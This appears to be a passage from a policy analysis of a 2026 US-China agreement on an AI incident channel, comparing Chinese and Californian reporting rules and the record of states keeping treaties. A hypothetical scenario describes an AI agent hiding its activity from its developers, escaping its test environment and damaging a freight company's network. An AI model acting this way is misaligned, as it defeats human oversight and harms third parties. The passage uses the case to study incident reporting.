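| | Chinese release | White House fact sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "China-U.S. AI dialogue" | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" |
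| Subject | AI-related risks and benefits | "Risks and benefits related to SI" |
| Channel | For AI-related incidents | For "SI incidents" |
| Next round | In November | By November |

According to the White House, the two sides agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese release, Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), did not use the term.

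In technical writing, "superintelligence" usually means a system that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task. Trump uses the word for AI in general, so the two texts probably cover the same thing. But a later administration could read the American version literally and decide that it excludes most accidents. The Chinese phrase could be read too broadly. The CAC would count a viral fake video of a party leader as an AI-related incident, and American officials would not want alerts about it.

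Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear what would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, by 17 November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The Chinese and American militaries also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum may be easier to put into practice because armed forces already have such channels.

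On 10 November, Bessent set higher expectations for the dialogue in Shenzhen, saying the two countries would share methods for testing models and create a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods would have been the first step to draw on either country's domestic rules.

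Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is much less clear whether the dialogue took place. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention the dialogue, the channel or shared tests. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent claimed a different result the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that no major military operation should begin without a human. If officials held the promised session, neither account records what it produced.

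Bessent's claim goes further than Xinhua's account, which contains nothing specific about weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. The understanding came two days before the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons ended without a mandate for a treaty.

Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that at the same summit Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. The leaders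 are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### A 72-hour promise

Suppose the channel opens in 2027 and both governments promise to use it within 72 hours of a serious AI incident, which they define as an AI system escaping its developer's control and damaging someone else's computers. Such an incident is plausible. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) discusses recent cases of agents that escaped test environments and broke into other systems.

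At 9 a.m. on a Monday, engineers at an AI company discover that an agent they were testing internally has hidden its activity from them, left its test environment and disabled part of a freight company's network in the same country. Nobody is hurt. The other government should be told within 72 hours, by 9 a.m. on Thursday.

In China, the engineers work for the Chengdu company that makes Lantern. The Interim Measures don't apply, because the agent was not a public service. The CAC's general measures on reporting network security incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, do apply, because they cover harm from software defects as well as attacks. If an incident causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000), the operator must tell the provincial CAC office within four hours, or sooner if it runs critical infrastructure. If losses exceed 20 million yuan, the provincial office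 must tell the national CAC within an hour. Officials in Beijing could therefore know by Monday afternoon.

But they might not learn that an AI did it. The freight company has the clearest duty to report because it runs the damaged network, and to the company the incident looks like an ordinary break-in. Lantern's developer could argue that its own network suffered no harm. If the losses came to 4 million yuan and the incident met none of the rule's other tests, such as a large leak of personal data, nobody would have to report on that schedule.

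In the United States, the engineers work for a large developer in San Francisco, and SB 53 sets a more useful test. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control, but only where that causes death or injury. The agent's deception could count separately if the agent used it to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company's lawyers could dispute each part. If they concluded that the law applied, the company would have 15 days from discovery to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. It would therefore have until Tuesday of the third week, 12 days after the deadline in Washington's promise to Beijing. The office may pass the report to the federal government but doesn't have to.

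SB 53 sets a shorter deadline of 24 hours, but only for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect at the start of 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident to the state. If a company took the full 72 hours, the federal government would have no time to pass on the news.

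No federal statute requires an AI developer to report that it has lost control of a model. A 2022 law on critical infrastructure calls for reports of major cyber incidents within 72 hours, but Congress left its scope to a rule that the responsible agency postponed into 2026. The law is also aimed at the victims of incidents, such as a freight company. In practice, the federal government would probably hear first from the developer, which would have good reasons to stay on friendly terms with the Commerce Department.

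| | Chengdu company | San Francisco company |
|---|---|---|
| Law that applies | CAC measures on network security incidents | SB 53 |
| What triggers a report | Size of the damage | Deception or injury by the model |
| Deadline | 4 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Who receives it | Provincial CAC office | State emergency office |
| Main gap | The report may not mention AI | The report may come too late |

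China could close the gap in its reporting rules more easily than the United States could. The Cyberspace Administration of China could add loss of control to its list of reportable incidents by amending its own measures, probably within months. The White House could order federal agencies to pass on what they know, but it would need a new law from Congress or an existing statute to make companies report. Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers report large training runs, and another president could use the act the same way.

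Even a government that had the report in time might not send it, because an account of how an agent broke into a network can reveal the weakness it used. Since 2021 Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days. The same rules forbid anyone to share unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Only the Chinese state could therefore send the warning, and its security services would have a say. American intelligence agencies also keep some software flaws secret for their own use, so officials in Washington would also argue over whether to send a warning.

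### Which government would keep its word

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether democracies make more reliable promises. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) gives the best-known argument that they do. A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down loses support at home, and voters can make that loss severe. Other scholars extended the idea to agreements. A promise that has gone through a legislature is hard to abandon quietly, because courts can enforce it, opponents can expose a breach and journalists can publish documents. Under SB 53, for example, employees who raise safety concerns have legal protection, and a Chinese official can read a company's safety plan online.

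An autocracy has fewer people who can object, so it can change its conduct quickly. In December 2018 Xi promised Trump that China would control all drugs related to fentanyl as a class, and the rule took effect five months later, on 1 May 2019. A similar change in the United States would normally need a statute or a long rulemaking. Having fewer people who can object also makes it easier for an autocracy to stop complying without anyone outside noticing.

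The clearest example of a state secretly breaking an agreement is the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, officials blamed tainted meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. A country could cheat on an AI agreement in the same way, because a laboratory can train a forbidden model in a data centre that looks like any other.

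Democracies tend to leave agreements in public. The United States withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 and, after accusing Russia of secretly developing a banned missile for years, from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. American commitments on AI are especially fragile because most of them are executive actions, such as Biden's executive order on AI, which lasted less than 15 months.

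Democracies can also break treaties in secret. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had built a model of a germ bomb and planned to make a stronger strain of anthrax. Officials called the work defensive, but some arms control experts thought it broke the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. It took several years for the work to become public, though the fact that reporters uncovered it supports the argument that openness makes violations harder to hide.

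Statistical research is mixed on whether democracies keep their promises more reliably than other states. Brett Ashley Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that democracies were less likely than other states to break their alliance treaties. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, found that democracies were less likely to come to an ally's aid, and suggested that rotating leaders and shifting majorities make it harder to honour old promises. Both studies concern wars, which are rare and very different from software testing.

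Research on regulation may be a better guide. Beth Simmons's *International Law and State Behavior* (2000) found that, among governments that had promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict payments for ordinary trade, those with a strong rule of law kept the promise more often, but democracy alone did not help. For AI, this would put the emphasis on courts and published rules. In reply, Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) argued that much of the apparent effect of signing came from the kind of country that chose to sign.

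George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states comply with most treaties because most treaties require little that the states would not have done anyway. The incident channel is such an agreement so far, since neither government has to change a law to answer a call. If both keep the promise, that will be little evidence of whether they would keep one that required them to stop a profitable model.

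A democracy and an autocracy may have particular trouble cooperating. In *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation* (1999), Leeds found that such pairs cooperated less than two democracies or two autocracies did. Two democracies can each bind themselves in ways the other can see, and two autocracies can both adjust quickly if circumstances change. But a democracy that has bound itself by statute can't adjust quickly if an autocratic partner stops complying.

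The United States and China have made one promise that resembles an AI agreement. In September 2015 Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies' benefit. The security firm FireEye, in *Red Line Drawn* (2016), counted about 60 break-ins a month by Chinese groups in early 2013 and fewer than 10 by May 2016. Much of the decline came before the agreement, when Xi was reorganising the armed forces and the United States had begun to indict Chinese officers. By late 2018 a senior American intelligence official was accusing China of breaking the agreement.

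American officials could make that accusation only because private firms and intelligence agencies could see the break-ins from outside. Outsiders might discover a missed 72-hour report in the same way if the agent had damaged foreign networks. Neither government has a comparable way to detect a model that the other's companies train but never release, or to check whether a human approved a strike.
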